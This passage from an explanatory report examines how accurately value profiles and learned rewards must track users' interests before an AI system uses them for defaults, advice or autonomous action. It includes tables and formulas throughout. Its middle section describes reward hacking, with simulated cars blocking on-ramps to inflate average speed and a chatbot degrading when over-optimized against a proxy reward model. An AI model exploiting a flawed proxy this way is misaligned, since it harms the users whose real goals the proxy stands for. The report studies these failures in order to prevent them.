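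|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +.17 | +.17 | +.17 |
| 10 | +.46 | +.26 | +.45 |
| 100 | +.75 | +.10 | +.59 |
| 1,000 | +.97 | −.18 | −.27 |

It would be almost impossible to tell the three cases apart by looking at the correlation, or by running a trial in which the system compared only two plans. But they differ greatly once the system searches through 1,000 plans.

Rewards inferred from people's choices have the same weakness. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that AI systems exploited flawed rewards even when those rewards had a significant positive correlation with the true ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observed this in several settings. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a sensible stand-in for short journeys until the system maximized it. The self-driving cars then blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving but left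 everyone else waiting. The researchers also trained a chatbot on a small reward model learned from human preferences and scored its responses with a larger one. Unrestrained training lowered the chatbot's score on the larger model from 16.4 to 9.2.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the true gain, with all gains in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in score − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*))

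*D* measures how far the system's choices depart from its usual ones. For a system that picks the best of *n* plans, *D* is exactly (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1). Such a system is *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1) times as likely to choose a plan that scores higher than a share *u* of all plans as it would be if picking at random. *D* is the average square of this ratio, minus 1.

With ten plans, *D* is 81/19, or about 4.26, and the gain in score is about 1.54. The lower limit is above zero only if 1.54 is greater than √4.26 × √(1 − *r*²), so *r* must be above .67. The threshold is .21 for two plans, .93 for 100 and .99 for 1,000. Below these thresholds, some relation with the same correlation would leave the user worse off than a random plan would. A correlation of .30 is enough to choose safely between two plans, but not among ten unless the developer knows more about the shape of the relation.

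The formula also suggests a remedy, penalizing the system for departing from its usual behavior. With the best version, the chatbot's score rose from 16.4 to 16.9. The recommended penalty is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), which is .95 for a correlation of .30 and still .44 for a correlation of .90. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work and also describes the penalty as keeping a system close to its usual behavior when the correlation is weak. An assistant's usual behavior could be the advice it would give without a profile, so a weak profile should only adjust that advice.

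### Accuracy for a default, for advice and for autonomous action

The least demanding use of a value score is to set a default that the user can change. Suppose users are evenly split between wanting cautious and adventurous travel suggestions. If their security scores correlate at .30 with this preference, a default based on each user's score will suit about 60 percent of them, compared with 50 percent for a single default. With any correlation above zero, fewer users have to change the setting.

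The benefit nearly disappears when most people want the same thing. If 80 percent want cautious suggestions, the system should switch a user to adventurous ones only if that user is more likely than not to want them. If security scores and preferences follow bell curves and have a correlation of .30, this is true only of people who score about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean on security, roughly one user in 400. With a correlation of .70, it is true of about one in nine. A developer should therefore find out how evenly users are split before personalizing a default.

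Defaults are low-risk only if people correct them. Suppose a single default is wrong for 50 users in 100, and 80 percent of them fix it, leaving 10 with the wrong setting. Suppose a personalized default is wrong for only 40. If people trust it more and fewer than 75 percent of them fix it, more than 10 will be left with the wrong setting. This is a realistic worry because *Who's in Charge?* found that users who handed decisions to the assistant often accepted its plans without changes.

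Corrections can also make results worse. *Putting a human in the loop* found that letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations made them more willing to use it but reduced accuracy. That matters less for settings that depend on what the user wants, because the user has the final say on those. Many people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data already distinguish what an AI should do by default from what it should do if someone asks.

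A standing profile for advice has to be more accurate, because the same error affects every answer and the user may never notice it. To place people in the correct half on a value a given share of the time, a score must correlate with the value at

sin(π × (share − 1/2))

which is the earlier formula in reverse. Being right about four users in five takes a correlation of .81, and being right about nine in ten takes .95. These are correlations with the value itself, so they can be much higher than any value-behavior correlation. If we treat the Dutch panel's one-year correlation of .53 as the reliability of a single questionnaire, its scores correlate with the lasting value at √.53, or about .73:

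| Questionnaires averaged | Correlation with the lasting value | Correct half on one value | Correct half on both of two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .73 | 76% | 58% |
| 2 | .83 | 81% | 66% |
| 4 | .90 | 86% | 74% |

The last column, which assumes that errors on the two values are independent, matters because Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system bases each answer on two main values. To be right about a single value for four users in five, a profile needs at least about two questionnaires. Being right for nine in ten would take about nine. These figures are optimistic, because someone who flatters themselves in the same way every time will look perfectly reliable. An assistant should therefore mention which priorities it has assumed whenever they affect its advice, so that the user can object.

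An autonomous system is the most demanding case, because it may compare thousands of plans and carry one out before the user sees it. The score it uses to rank plans would need a correlation of .99 with the user's benefit to guarantee an improvement from searching through 1,000 plans, according to the calculation for the best of *n* plans. Neither value scores nor inferred rewards have been shown to be nearly that accurate. Combining the two would help, but probably not enough to make unlimited search safe.

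Such a system could still use a value profile, for example by generating only a few ordinary plans, using the profile to choose among them, and asking the user to approve anything hard to reverse. Hannah's assistant could move a routine call to the morning and tell her afterward, but it should ask before turning down a promotion to keep her evenings free.
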